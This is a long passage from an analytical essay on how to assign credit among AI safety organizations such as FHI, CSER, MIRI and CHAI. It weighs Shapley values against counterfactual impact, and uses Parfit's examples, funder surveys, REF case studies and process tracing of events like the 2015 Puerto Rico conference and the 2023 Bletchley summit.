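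Sempere illustrates the same problem with a vaccination example. A state government in India spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. The government and the charity share the credit for those 500,000 equally, so the charity gets 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government is counted as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each. In this example the charity still looks far cheaper than the government agencies, at about $17 per vaccination, but its apparent cost has risen more than fivefold because the government was counted as ten agencies instead of one.

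The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), which argues against sharing credit in general, extends the problem of deciding who counts. Suppose a donor can pay $100 to have life-saving medicine delivered by either a person or a robot. If people take a share of the credit and robots don't, the donor is credited with twice as much good for choosing the robot, which is absurd because the patient gets the same medicine either way.

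### Several groups attempting the same problem

In research, nobody knows beforehand which group will succeed. Suppose that N groups are trying to solve a problem worth V, and that each has an independent chance p of solving it. A group makes a difference only if it succeeds and all the others fail, so its expected counterfactual impact is

pV(1 − p)^(N−1).

The chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The groups are identical, so each has an equal share of the expected value, and its Shapley value is

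V(1 − (1 − p)^N) / N.

If five groups each have a 30% chance of success (an invented figure), each group's counterfactual impact is about 0.07V and its Shapley value is about 0.17V.

The gap is easier to understand if the groups start work one after another. The first adds 0.3V. The second adds 0.21V, because it matters only if the first fails, and the others add about 0.15V, 0.10V and 0.07V. Each group's Shapley value is the average of these five figures, and its counterfactual impact is the last of them. A donor deciding whether to fund a fifth group therefore needs the last figure, 0.07V. But the five groups' counterfactual impacts add up to 0.36V, while the field produces 0.83V.

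If every alignment group is very unlikely to succeed, and there aren't too many of them, the choice of rule hardly matters. With five groups and a 1% chance each, both figures are about 0.01V, because two groups will almost never solve the same problem. The formulas also assume that the groups succeed or fail independently. Groups that share staff and ideas will tend to succeed or fail together, which makes each of them easier to do without.

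### Parfit's rescue missions

The philosophical argument about shared credit mostly goes back to "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The first mistake is the share-of-the-total view, which holds that everyone who helps produce a benefit counts as producing an equal share of it.

Parfit's main counterexample involves a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift, and only four are available. One of them could instead go elsewhere and save fifty other people alone. This rescuer's share of the mine rescue would be 25 lives, so on the share-of-the-total view he should leave. But then the hundred miners would die, and fifty fewer people would survive overall. Parfit concluded that the rescuer should consider the whole difference his choice makes. On this view each of the four saves a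 hundred lives, with the help of the others, and Parfit saw no problem with that.

Sharing credit can also draw people into work that doesn't need them. In another version, four people will save the miners whether or not a fifth joins them, and the fifth could save ten people elsewhere. An equal share of the mine rescue credits him with 20 lives, so he joins, and the ten people he could have saved die. A researcher choosing between a famous, crowded project and a small, neglected one could make the same mistake.

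The Shapley value is less crude than an equal share because, as Sempere notes, it can account for what each participant could have done instead. If the calculation for the four rescuers includes the fifty people whom one of them could save alone, he adds 50 lives when he comes first, second or third in the order and 100 when he comes last. His Shapley value is (50 + 50 + 50 + 100) / 4 = 62.5 lives. That is more than the 50 he could save alone, so he stays. An evaluator who left out the alternative would get 25 and send him away. Parfit's example therefore doesn't refute the Shapley value, though comparing 100 with 50 gives the same answer with less work.

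Parfit found overdetermination harder. If two people shoot him at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot makes a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither person did wrong. In the book, he called it a second mistake to consider only the effects of single acts, and argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. To keep bystanders out of the set, he defined it as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. But some cases have no single smallest group. If five people stand on the platform when four are enough, any two of them could have ruined the rescue by leaving.

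Four years later, Parfit decided that "the mistake was mine". In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he argued that we can explain these cases without appealing to sets of acts if we distinguish what an act did from what the person had reason to expect. A gunman who knew nothing of the other had every reason to think that his shot would kill someone who would otherwise live. That is enough to blame him, even though his shot made no difference. Petersson observes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that the original argument rested mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harm, so a good alternative explanation of those intuitions would remove much of its support.

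The later view suggests another way to judge redundant organizations. Suppose that, in the book example, convening body A planned its meetings when it reasonably thought B had a 60% chance of holding some. Given that the book was already out, the expected difference from A's meetings was 0.4 × 90 = 36 units. B did hold meetings, so A's counterfactual impact was zero in hindsight, but A still made a good decision. If A had known that B would go ahead, the expected difference would have been zero and A should have done something else. A funder judging A's management would learn more from the expected difference of 36 than from the hindsight impact of zero or the Shapley value of 15.

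### Choosing where to give

Sempere wants funders to use the Shapley value to make decisions as well as to assign credit. His main reason is that people who each try to maximize their own counterfactual impact may achieve less together. In an example he takes from Rohin Shah, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly pay for a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each can pay for a separate project worth 10. If Alice expects Bob to give to the joint project, her counterfactual impact is 15 units if she joins him and 10 if she doesn't, so she joins. Bob reasons the same way, and they produce 15 units when they could have produced 20. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so maximizing it would have led both to fund the separate projects.

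*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* replies that counterfactual reasoning gives the right answer in such cases if we consider what the others would actually do. If Bob would abandon the joint project when Alice did, her leaving would lead to 20 units, so she should leave. If Bob would stay regardless, she should give to the joint project, because 15 units is more than 10.

This is good advice for Alice, but it doesn't solve the problem she shares with Bob. If each rightly expects the other to stay, both stay. Neither has made an error, but the world is 5 units worse off than it could have been. Parfit describes people in this position as standing on a lower peak, where anyone who moves alone goes downhill and they can reach the higher peak only by moving together. He compares overdetermination to a flat valley, where one person moving alone changes nothing. The obvious remedy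 for Alice and Bob is to talk to each other.

Using shares can also lead to worse outcomes. Suppose that Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can complete it and add 15 units or give elsewhere and add 10. If she compares her 7.5-unit share with 10, she gives elsewhere, which is the worse option. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes applying the Shapley value only while the other people's decisions are still "live". Bob's payment is then treated as fixed, Alice is the only participant left, and her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact of 15.

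David Manheim, who quotes Ord's remark in the discussion of his post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, thinks large funders can seldom treat other funders' decisions as settled. They give every year and other funders adjust, so even a funder that decides last this year will not always be last. This seems right about Coefficient Giving, whose grants other donors watch closely. It is less convincing for someone giving $10,000 to CHAI, who can usually treat everyone else's plans as fixed.

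Manheim's example is the COVID-19 vaccines from Oxford–AstraZeneca, Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna. If each project had an independent 50% chance of success, each had only a 12.5% chance of being the sole success. Together these add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one project would succeed was 87.5%. Manheim worried that funders who judged each project by its 12.5% might turn down all three when some were well worth funding. A commenter replied that the 12.5% is correct only if the other two projects are going ahead, so it is wrong if their funders are hesitating for the same reason.

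The discussion also produced a case in which both rules fail. Success is worth 8 units, each of three groups would have a 50% chance of it, and each attempt costs 2:

| Groups that try | Expected value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

One or two of the three groups should try. But each has a Shapley value of a third of a unit after costs, so all three try and waste a unit. If each instead assumes that the other two will try, it expects to add 1 unit at a cost of 2, so none of them tries and they lose even more. They do best if they agree on who should try.

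This case also counts against Sempere's claim that people who maximize their Shapley value per dollar will together get the most from their money. The Shapley value here averages the contributions of all three groups, but deciding whether there should be a third group requires knowing what the third would add.

Commenters persuaded Manheim that Shapley values were the wrong tool for choosing what to fund. He did not accept their alternative, modeling counterfactuals better, because he thought it amounted to telling funders to get the right answer. Funders often don't know each other's plans, and they won't learn them from a better formula.

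### Rewarding past work and coordinating funders

A reader commenting on *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* argues that a rule for dividing a fixed amount of credit doesn't also have to be a rule for deciding what to do. Much of the dispute goes away if these two tasks are kept separate.

A funder who wants to reward past work has a fixed amount to share out. Suppose it offers a $90,000 prize for the shift in the book example. If it pays by counterfactual impact, the book's author gets everything, and the two convening bodies get nothing and may not bother next time. If the shift had needed all three, the funder would owe each of them $90,000, or $270,000 in total. If it pays by Shapley value, it always divides exactly the money available. Part of Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI was recognition for early work, and a share of the credit is a reasonable guide to such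 a payment.

Even for rewards, the Shapley value depends on combinations that would never have occurred. In four of the six orders, at least one convening body exists before the book, when nobody has yet made the argument it would discuss. Sempere would answer that the orders aren't meant to describe what happened. Averaging over them stops anyone from gaining credit through timing, as Alice could if she waited for Bob to pay and then claimed all 15 units.

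That answers the complaint about history, but putting a value on every combination of organizations is still difficult in practice. For the five organizations compared here, counterfactual impact requires estimates for six worlds, the actual one and one without each organization, while the Shapley value requires estimates for 32. One of those 32 contains LCFI and MIRI but not CSER, FHI or CHAI, and since CSER takes credit for launching LCFI, it isn't clear that such a world makes sense. The evaluator would have to guess what LCFI would have been like with different founders, and readers couldn't tell from the precise final shares how many such guesses went into them.

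The Shapley value can also reward organizations for doing nothing. In Sempere's hiring example, a job is worth 100 units and any of three idle applicants could do it. The employer gets 75 units and each applicant gets 8.3, including the two who were turned down. Now suppose that only A held meetings about the book, but B would have held them if A had not. The Shapley values are still 60 for the book and 15 each for A and B. If the evaluator takes B's willingness to step in as given, the book gets all 90 units and A gets none, because the meetings would have happened anyway. If the evaluator leaves B out altogether, the book and A get 45 each. Most people awarding a prize would refuse to pay B, but they would then have to decide whether B's willingness to step in should reduce A's share.

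Shares may be more useful between funders who want to avoid each waiting for the other to pay. In the earlier hypothetical example, a project was worth 100 units, either of two funders could pay for it, and each had a next-best grant worth 60. Either funder alone would produce 100 units, but together they can produce 160, because one can pay for the project while the other makes its next-best grant. A funder adds 100 if it joins first and 60 if it joins second, so each has a Shapley value of 80, the average of the two, no matter which of them pays for the project. If they agree beforehand to credit themselves with 80 each, neither will look better for having waited.

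The agreement requires both funders to accept the same values for the project and for each other's next-best grants. If one thinks technical research does most to reduce the risk from AI and the other thinks policy work does, they don't have a single total to divide. Each could calculate shares using its own values, but the two sets of shares would differ.

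## Tracing who contributed to a field-wide shift

Any rule for dividing credit, from equal shares to the Shapley value, requires facts about who did what. Larks mostly avoided having to establish these facts by judging organizations on their papers and leaving out their outreach. He explained in 2020 that papers were much easier to measure. Interest in AI safety had grown a great deal, but he found it "hard to work out who to credit for this". He also believed that progress depended on persuading AI researchers through good technical work, and that policy outreach to the general public was probably harmful.

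Leaving outreach out values it at exactly zero, which neither of his two reasons supports. A reviewer who thinks outreach is harmful should deduct something for it, while one who can't tell who caused a change should be less certain about every organization that might have caused it.

Leaving out workshops, conferences and policy advice most understates the contributions of CSER and LCFI, which put much of their effort into workshops and advising officials. It also understates those of FHI, whose researchers gave evidence to parliamentary committees, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which is best known in this period for a conference. Even MIRI is affected somewhat, because it ran workshops that drew people into the field. CHAI is probably affected least. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* similarly covers technical papers and blog posts but leaves out policy and strategy.

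### Asking people what influenced them

One way to find out what made a field grow is to ask the people who joined it. In autumn 2020, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future, often by reducing risks from AI or pandemics. They wanted to know what had led these people to the work, so that Open Philanthropy could make better grants.

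The survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in each field to recommend others with valuable careers, preferably ones whose promise had become clear since mid-2017. The rough bar for a recommendation was that the adviser should be willing to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organization to keep the person in the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) answered. Open Philanthropy offered each of them $200 for a questionnaire that probably took around three hours. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one, and that 61% had studied at one of 15 leading universities.

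Respondents first wrote down, without prompting, whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with the usual outcome for people of similar background and ability, such as their siblings or classmates. They then chose their four most important factors. After that, they were shown a list of 34 organizations, writings and discussion groups and rated each one. An influence received 1 point if it had slightly helped, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, with matching deductions for hindering. Respondents then picked the three items on the list that had helped them most.

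Rose calculated four scores for each influence from these answers: its share of the top-four choices, the share of respondents who mentioned it unprompted, its share of the points and its share of the top-three choices. Each score also had a weighted version, which gave more weight to respondents whose careers Open Philanthropy and its advisers considered more valuable. When a respondent credited two things together, Rose generally split the credit between them. MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, each got half the credit for the workshops they ran jointly. CFAR's co-founder Anna Salamon recommended this split, so it relied on the judgment of one of the two organizations being credited.

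According to Rose, the influences that did well on most of the scores were:

- 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice
- the Centre for Effective Altruism
- university and local effective altruism groups
- FHI
- the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer

Organizations received 60% to 70% of the reported impact among the 34 listed items, and books, blog posts and other writings received 20% to 30%. The most helpful item earned about 40 times as many points as the least helpful, although Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts mattered over 100 times as much as the rest.

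FHI placed in the top five by that score even though fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents put it among their top four factors. Open Philanthropy's own position varied even more, from first or second when respondents chose from the list to 13th or 15th when they answered unprompted. Rose suggested mostly ignoring its ranking, because respondents knew Open Philanthropy was asking and might have been crediting it for funding other items on the list.

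People are not very good at explaining their own careers. In a sample of 50 responses, about a fifth named an organization, piece of writing or group as a top factor and later preferred a different one from the list. Respondents who are asked whether an organization helped may instead answer whether they like it. The questionnaire included a question about whether something else would have had a similar effect, but none of the four scores uses the answers. The scores therefore measure how much people felt an influence had contributed, without adjusting for whether it was replaceable.

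The choice of respondents is a more serious problem. Open Philanthropy surveyed people it already thought valuable, so if it tends to favour people who think like FHI's researchers, FHI will score well. Some of the advisers who recommended respondents worked at organizations on the list, and leaders of 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, MIRI, CFAR and FHI advised on the survey's design. These leaders may have affected which items were on the list and how the questions described them, though they couldn't dictate the answers. Rose acknowledges that the survey mostly missed people whom an organization had driven away from the field.

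The survey is also little help in comparing the five organizations in this reference. Rose published only the ten best results for each score, to avoid making the rest look bad. FHI is the only one of the five that Rose singled out as a leading influence, and even its result is hard to interpret because the survey listed Bostrom's writings separately. Likewise, much of the influence an evaluator might credit to MIRI was counted under Yudkowsky's writings.

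Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023. Asya, in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, gives the unprompted top-four influences of 329 people:

| Influence | Respondents who listed it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 |
| FHI | 9 |
| MATS | 6 |

At most 21 of the 329 respondents, or about 6%, listed Bostrom's writing or FHI. CSER, LCFI, CHAI and MIRI are not in the published table, whose smallest entries have five mentions. FHI may still have been important, because people tend to remember the most recent thing that influenced them. A student who joined a university group in 2021 might credit the group, even if most of the ideas on its reading list came from FHI and MIRI.

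One career Asya describes has several such links. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, received a copy of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* from somebody in his first week at university in 2015. He later started safety research with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, then joined MATS, and founded Apollo after concluding that nobody was testing for deception. Bostrom, whoever gave him the book, the fund and MATS could all claim a part in Apollo. Asya works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds MATS, and wrote the article to encourage more people to do this kind of work, so it naturally features careers in which such programs mattered.

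Both surveys cover people who ended up in or near the field. An established machine learning professor who began to take AI risk seriously in 2015 but kept her old research topic probably would not have received an invitation, and neither would a government minister.

### What universities have to show

UK universities have a financial reason to trace their influence. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic assessment, helps determine how much public research funding each university receives. Since 2014 it has included case studies of how research changed something outside academia.

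REF guidance for the 2029 round (REF, 2025) requires research to have made a "distinct and material contribution" to the outcome. It adds that without the research, the outcome "would not have occurred or would have been significantly reduced". This second condition is a counterfactual test, although the first looks like a test of whether an organization played a real part (a contribution test). Both phrases also appeared in REF's consultation draft for the 2021 round.

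If two centres brief a minister and either briefing would have been enough, the rule, read literally, would disqualify both. It would also let three universities each claim an outcome that needed all of them, and the guidance explicitly allows several universities to claim the same impact. The REF can work this way because it grades each claim separately and doesn't need the claims to sum to the total impact.

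The baseline also differs from a donor's because it removes the research but leaves the organization in place. *Superintelligence* could therefore pass the test even if Bostrom would have written it in an ordinary Oxford philosophy post, in which case FHI would have made no difference to the book's existence.

Universities choose their strongest examples for impact case studies and write them to persuade. Bournemouth University's *New study published comparing high scoring and low scoring impact case studies* (2020) reports that case studies express less uncertainty than academic writing normally does. Under the draft rules for 2021, the REF's staff held the supporting evidence and passed it to the assessors only on request. The assessors score each case study, then combine the scores into a single profile for the university's work in that subject. REF's *Impact case study database* contains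 eight case studies from Oxford's philosophers, so the published results don't show what score the one about FHI received.

### Oxford's case for FHI

The University of Oxford's main claim in *AI*, its case study about FHI for the 2021 round, is that *Superintelligence* changed public understanding of AI and led to new policies and funding. Oxford writes that the book had sold over 250,000 copies and reached over 7 million people. The second figure appears to come from Bostrom's TED talk, which had 4.8 million views on TED's own site and 2.2 million on YouTube. One person can account for several views, and someone can watch a few minutes of a talk without changing their mind.

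The evidence that FHI influenced policy mostly shows only that recommendations came after its researchers gave advice. Bostrom gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on 10 October 2017, and the committee later recommended more funding for PhD places in AI. But a government-commissioned review of the AI industry, led by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, had recommended more PhD places that same month, and universities generally favour such funding, so the committee might well have recommended it without hearing from Bostrom. The committee also wanted applicants for AI grants to show that they understood how others might misuse their research. Fewer witnesses would have had a reason to suggest this, so it is better evidence of FHI's influence, though it is still only a recommendation.

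Oxford's best evidence is about funding. The university cites an August 2015 report in which Open Philanthropy recommended the book, and a September 2016 post in which Karnofsky named the book among his reasons for taking AI risk seriously. Both were public years before Oxford submitted its REF case study, so nobody wrote them to support it. An October 2020 email from an Open Philanthropy programme officer is weaker evidence, because by then Open Philanthropy had given FHI £14.9 million and had reason to think well of it. The officer also credits Bostrom's work on "astronomical waste", the argument that delaying humanity's expansion into space loses an enormous amount of value. Bostrom published that argument in 2003, two years before FHI existed.

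According to the University of Oxford, Open Philanthropy had committed $114.8 million to AI risk since 2015, but even the better documents do not justify crediting the book with all of it. Karnofsky gave the book as one of several reasons. He had published a long critique of MIRI in 2012, so he already knew the basic argument and may have been moving towards it for other reasons.

### Cambridge's case for CSER

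The University of Cambridge submitted a case study on CSER with stronger statements about what would have happened without the centre's work. A coordinator of the parliamentary group for future generations said the group would not exist without CSER's research. Lord Bird, the group's co-chair, said the same of his campaign and his draft bill on future generations.

Other evidence supports the claim about the parliamentary group. A 2018 paper by a Cambridge PhD student affiliated with CSER recommended such a group, and CSER researchers then created one with MPs and peers and hosted its secretariat for a year. Few steps separated the paper from the group, and the same people took most of them. The claim about the bill is weaker because Wales had passed a law on the well-being of future generations in 2015, so Bird had a model to follow whether or not CSER existed. CSER might still have affected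 the bill's details.

Both universities claim credit for *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 authors that followed a workshop organized by FHI and CSER. The University of Cambridge also says that OpenAI delayed publishing some results in early 2019 "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". But two of the report's authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI when it came out, and its lead author, Miles Brundage, left FHI for OpenAI in August 2018. The report may have persuaded OpenAI, or OpenAI's staff may have put a policy they already favoured into the report. Even without the report, Brundage might have made the same case as an OpenAI employee. Cambridge's supporting testimonial comes from the Partnership on AI, which did not make the decision to delay publication. A draft of OpenAI's publication policy from before the workshop would be far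 more informative than this testimonial.

The evidence for CSER's claimed influence on the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI is a copy of the advice that CSER submitted, which proves only that CSER sent it. To show influence, CSER would need something like a sentence in the white paper that matched CSER's wording and was missing from earlier drafts.

### Process tracing and contribution analysis

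Looking for such a sentence is an example of process tracing, a method that historians have long used informally and political scientists have made more systematic. The researcher sets out each step by which a cause might have led to an outcome, does the same for rival explanations, and looks for evidence predicted by one explanation but not another.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified evidence by what it would prove. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to remain plausible, but passing does little to confirm it. For example, a book can't have caused a conference that was fully planned before anybody read it. Passing a "smoking-gun test" strongly confirms an explanation, but failing proves little, because most influence leaves no record. An email in which the organizers said they got the idea from the book would be a smoking gun.

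Probabilities make the difference clearer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a book was an important cause of a conference:

| Evidence | Chance of it if the book mattered | Chance of it if not | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning began after the book came out | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2% |
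| An organizer's email credits the book | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

If the two explanations start out equally likely, and the email is 20% likely under one and 1% likely under the other, Bayes' rule gives the first a 95% probability: 0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 95%. How far the odds shift depends on how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. A testimonial from a grateful partner barely changes them, because the partner would probably have written it either way.

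Contribution analysis applies similar reasoning to programs and organizations. John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, developed it around 2000 for cases where no control group is possible. An evaluator using the method writes down the program's theory of change, which is the chain of steps from its activities to the result, and the assumptions behind each step. She gathers the existing evidence, writes a provisional account of what the program contributed, and asks where a sceptic would attack it. She then collects more evidence on the weak steps and revises the account.

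Mayne considers it reasonable to conclude that a program contributed if it did what it planned, the evidence supports each step, and the evaluator has considered the other main influences. Because this is a test of contribution, two redundant programs could both pass. The test doesn't produce a percentage, but an evaluator who wants to calculate Shapley values could use it to decide which organizations to include.

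### How AI risk became a mainstream subject

Before 2014, few established AI researchers talked publicly about the danger of losing control of very capable systems. By the end of 2015, many had signed a letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial, and some had grants to do it. One explanation is that *Superintelligence* made concern about this danger respectable, the Puerto Rico conference brought together mainstream researchers and the people raising the concern, the letter showed that the two groups agreed on something, and new funding paid for research based on that agreement.

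| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2014 | Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warn about superintelligent AI in the *Independent* |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain |
| August 2014 | The *Economist* covers the book and Elon Musk recommends it |
| 22 September 2014 | Bostrom speaks at Google DeepMind |
| 2–5 January 2015 | FLI holds the Puerto Rico conference |
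| 11 January 2015 | FLI publishes the open letter |
| 15 January 2015 | FLI announces Musk's $10 million gift |
| March 2015 | Bostrom gives his TED talk |
| July 2015 | FLI announces grants to 37 research teams |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy publishes its report on AI risk |
| September 2015 | CSER's first postdoctoral researchers start work |

Part of Oxford's account doesn't fit the dates. Bostrom's TED talk came two months after the conference, and the BBC interview and *New Yorker* profile that Oxford also cites came later in 2015. The talk's 7 million views can't explain why anyone went to Puerto Rico or signed the letter in its first weeks. If Bostrom's book had an effect by then, it was through its early readers.

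The article in the *Independent* appeared two months before the book, which weakens the idea that the book started the shift. Russell, the most prominent AI researcher among the article's authors, had been thinking about the question since at least 1995, when the first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig ended with a section called "What if we do succeed?". Musk was also worried before the book came out. He told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on what they were doing. Either man could have seen a draft or heard Bostrom's arguments in person, which would strengthen the case for crediting FHI but not the case for crediting the book.

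There is better evidence that *Superintelligence* affected what the researchers agreed on. A document on research priorities accompanied the letter and cited the book. Daniel Dewey, who worked at FHI at the time, wrote the document with Russell and Tegmark. FHI was therefore directly involved in writing the agenda, and readers don't have to infer its influence from the timing.

Bostrom's influence also began before 2014. REF's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, Oxford's case study for the 2014 round, already claimed that his work on existential risk had attracted huge public attention. If that is right, the book's effect in 2014 added to an effect he and FHI were already having. FHI left few records from the time that would help separate the two. According to *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, it doesn't seem to have published annual or achievement reports in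 these years. Oxford's later case study came at least six years after the book, when its success was well known.

A rival explanation is that AI had become more impressive. Neural networks made a large advance in image recognition in 2012, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The letter fits this explanation quite well. It says that research on AI's benefits and pitfalls is timely because of steady progress in AI, and it refers to a panel that the main American AI association held in 2008–09. It mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, so a researcher could sign it without accepting anything in Bostrom's book.

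However, progress alone doesn't explain why the discussion included long-term control. Researchers worried only by better image recognition might have written about jobs, privacy or weapons. The priorities document covers those subjects, but it also includes a section on keeping control of very capable systems, which was the special interest of FHI and MIRI. The most likely explanation is that progress made researchers willing to listen, and the existing safety groups supplied much of what they heard about long-term control. If so, the shift would have happened at some point without the book, perhaps later and with less attention to control.

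FLI's conference, its letter and Musk's gift came within two weeks of each other. The conference and the letter were almost certainly linked, since FLI organized both and many participants were among the first to sign. Musk attended the conference and was on FLI's advisory board, so he might have decided to give because of what he heard there, or he might have promised the money beforehand. The timing is consistent with both, but messages between Musk and FLI from late 2014 would show which happened.

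The money clearly affected who did safety research, because 37 teams now had grants for it. Some would have done related work anyway. Russell, for example, already wanted to work on the problem. The most informative applicants would be those who had never published on safety. Comparing the ones who narrowly won a grant with the ones who narrowly missed one would show whether the money drew new people in or mainly supported people who had already decided to work on safety.

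CSER says it helped organize the conference. Cambridge's REF case study mentions neither the conference nor the letter, but that is not strong evidence against the claim, because the REF excludes effects on academic research, and getting AI researchers interested in safety is largely such an effect. A case study also has to be based on the university's own research, and CSER had done very little research by January 2015.

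Nine researchers are on the case study's staff list for Cambridge, but only Huw Price and the economist Partha Dasgupta were working for the university at the time of the conference. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER from the beginning, has a Cambridge start date of April 2015. In January 2015, CSER was therefore mostly founders with a name, some contacts and some part-time help. That may be enough for a conference. Martin Rees's reputation, in particular, could have reassured scientists who might have ignored an invitation from strangers.

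But the founders could have lent their reputations and contacts without a centre. Jaan Tallinn co-founded both FLI and CSER, and would presumably have supported the conference in either role. The case study says CSER influenced FLI, and cites a testimonial from FLI's president. An evaluator would want to know what that influence was. If CSER's staff drafted invitations, suggested speakers or persuaded reluctant researchers to come, the records should show it. If CSER's contribution was mostly Tallinn's, crediting CSER would count him twice, once for each organization he co-founded.

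On this evidence, FLI's role in the conference and the letter is well established, and so is FHI's role in the research agenda. The book probably influenced funders and some researchers. CSER's role is plausible but poorly documented, and nothing here shows that the conference depended on CSER. MIRI may deserve more attention than it gets in these documents, because its ideas reached mainstream researchers largely through other people's writing, including Bostrom's.

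### The 2023 AI Safety Summit

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognizing that the most capable AI systems could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* lists the summit among the events its grantees contributed to.

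At the end of March 2023, the government published a white paper on AI in which it favoured light regulation and said little about catastrophic risk. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit in early June. CSER, LCFI and FHI had been advising officials for years by then, so their advice can't by itself explain why the government changed its emphasis in those ten weeks.

Several recent events could explain it. ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation, and GPT-4 came out in March. That month, FLI published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and at the end of the month hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the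 statement and had also been at Sunak's meeting, so the effects of the two would be hard to separate.

ChatGPT was available in most countries, though, and only one government responded by hosting a safety summit, so something about the UK must have made a difference. Britain had unusually many people who had worked on these risks, many of them trained at Oxford or Cambridge, and the government could call on them at short notice. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as a team at FHI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had recruited Jess Whittlestone from CSER, both attended the summit. But Britain also had DeepMind's headquarters and a prime minister with a personal interest in technology who was looking for an international role after Brexit. A government with those advantages might have hosted a summit even if the academic centres had never existed, perhaps with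 more on the agenda about jobs and investment.

To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need the briefings that officials wrote for Sunak in April and May 2023 and the early drafts of the summit's agenda. If drafts written before the meeting with the companies mentioned catastrophic risk, that would support the explanation that credits the advisers. UK government papers normally go to the National Archives after 20 years, so historians may not see them until 2043.

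## Why the reasoning can favour technical groups or broad-mandate centres

The archives won't open until 2043, too late for a donor choosing between organizations in 2026. Without better records, evaluators rely on general arguments about which kind of organization adds more. Some of these arguments favour technical groups and others favour broad-mandate centres, and there is a reasonable reply to each.

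### Arguments for technical groups

Technical groups leave better evidence. A CHAI paper has authors and a date, and anyone can look up whether other researchers used its method. When a Cambridge centre briefs an official, there may be no record of what the official thought beforehand. Organizations raising money also have a reason to exaggerate, so donors can sensibly put more trust in claims that outsiders can check.

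But a paper shows only that the group wrote it, not whether it matters or whether somebody else was about to write the same thing. In *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Flint says he would most like donors to fund technical work that deepens our understanding of how to build beneficial AI. He asks which papers from 2012 or 2018 did that, and finds the question "fearsomely difficult" even with years of hindsight. If he is right, the impact of a technical group's papers is almost as hard to see as that of a conversation with an official, even though the papers themselves are easy to trace.

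Some technical groups don't leave many papers either. Because of its secrecy, MIRI published almost nothing in 2018, according to Larks.

Technical groups also spend nearly all their money on AI safety, while a centre like CSER spends much of its budget on other subjects. For a donor who cares only about AI, a pound given to CSER's general budget therefore buys less AI safety work. But some of CSER's funding, such as the Grantham Foundation's money for a post in environmental risk, presumably would not have gone to alignment research otherwise. An evaluator who gives CSER no credit for its environmental research should also exclude its cost.

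### Larks's argument about replaceability

Larks argued that some safety research would happen without help from donors. Some researchers try to make today's machine learning systems safer, on the assumption that far more capable AI will develop from them. They can test their ideas quickly, but Larks thought their work was easier to replace. The maker of a self-driving car has to stop it from hitting people whether or not anyone donates to AI safety, so he expected private companies to solve that problem themselves.

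Other researchers reason directly about problems that would arise only with superintelligent systems, as MIRI did for most of its history. Larks thought this work was "less likely to be produced exogenously", meaning that people who don't share the concern are less likely to do it for their own reasons. By contrast, he suspected that people already in the field would write many strategy papers anyway, out of interest, and he rarely learned much from such papers. He made an exception for papers about which technical approach is more promising.

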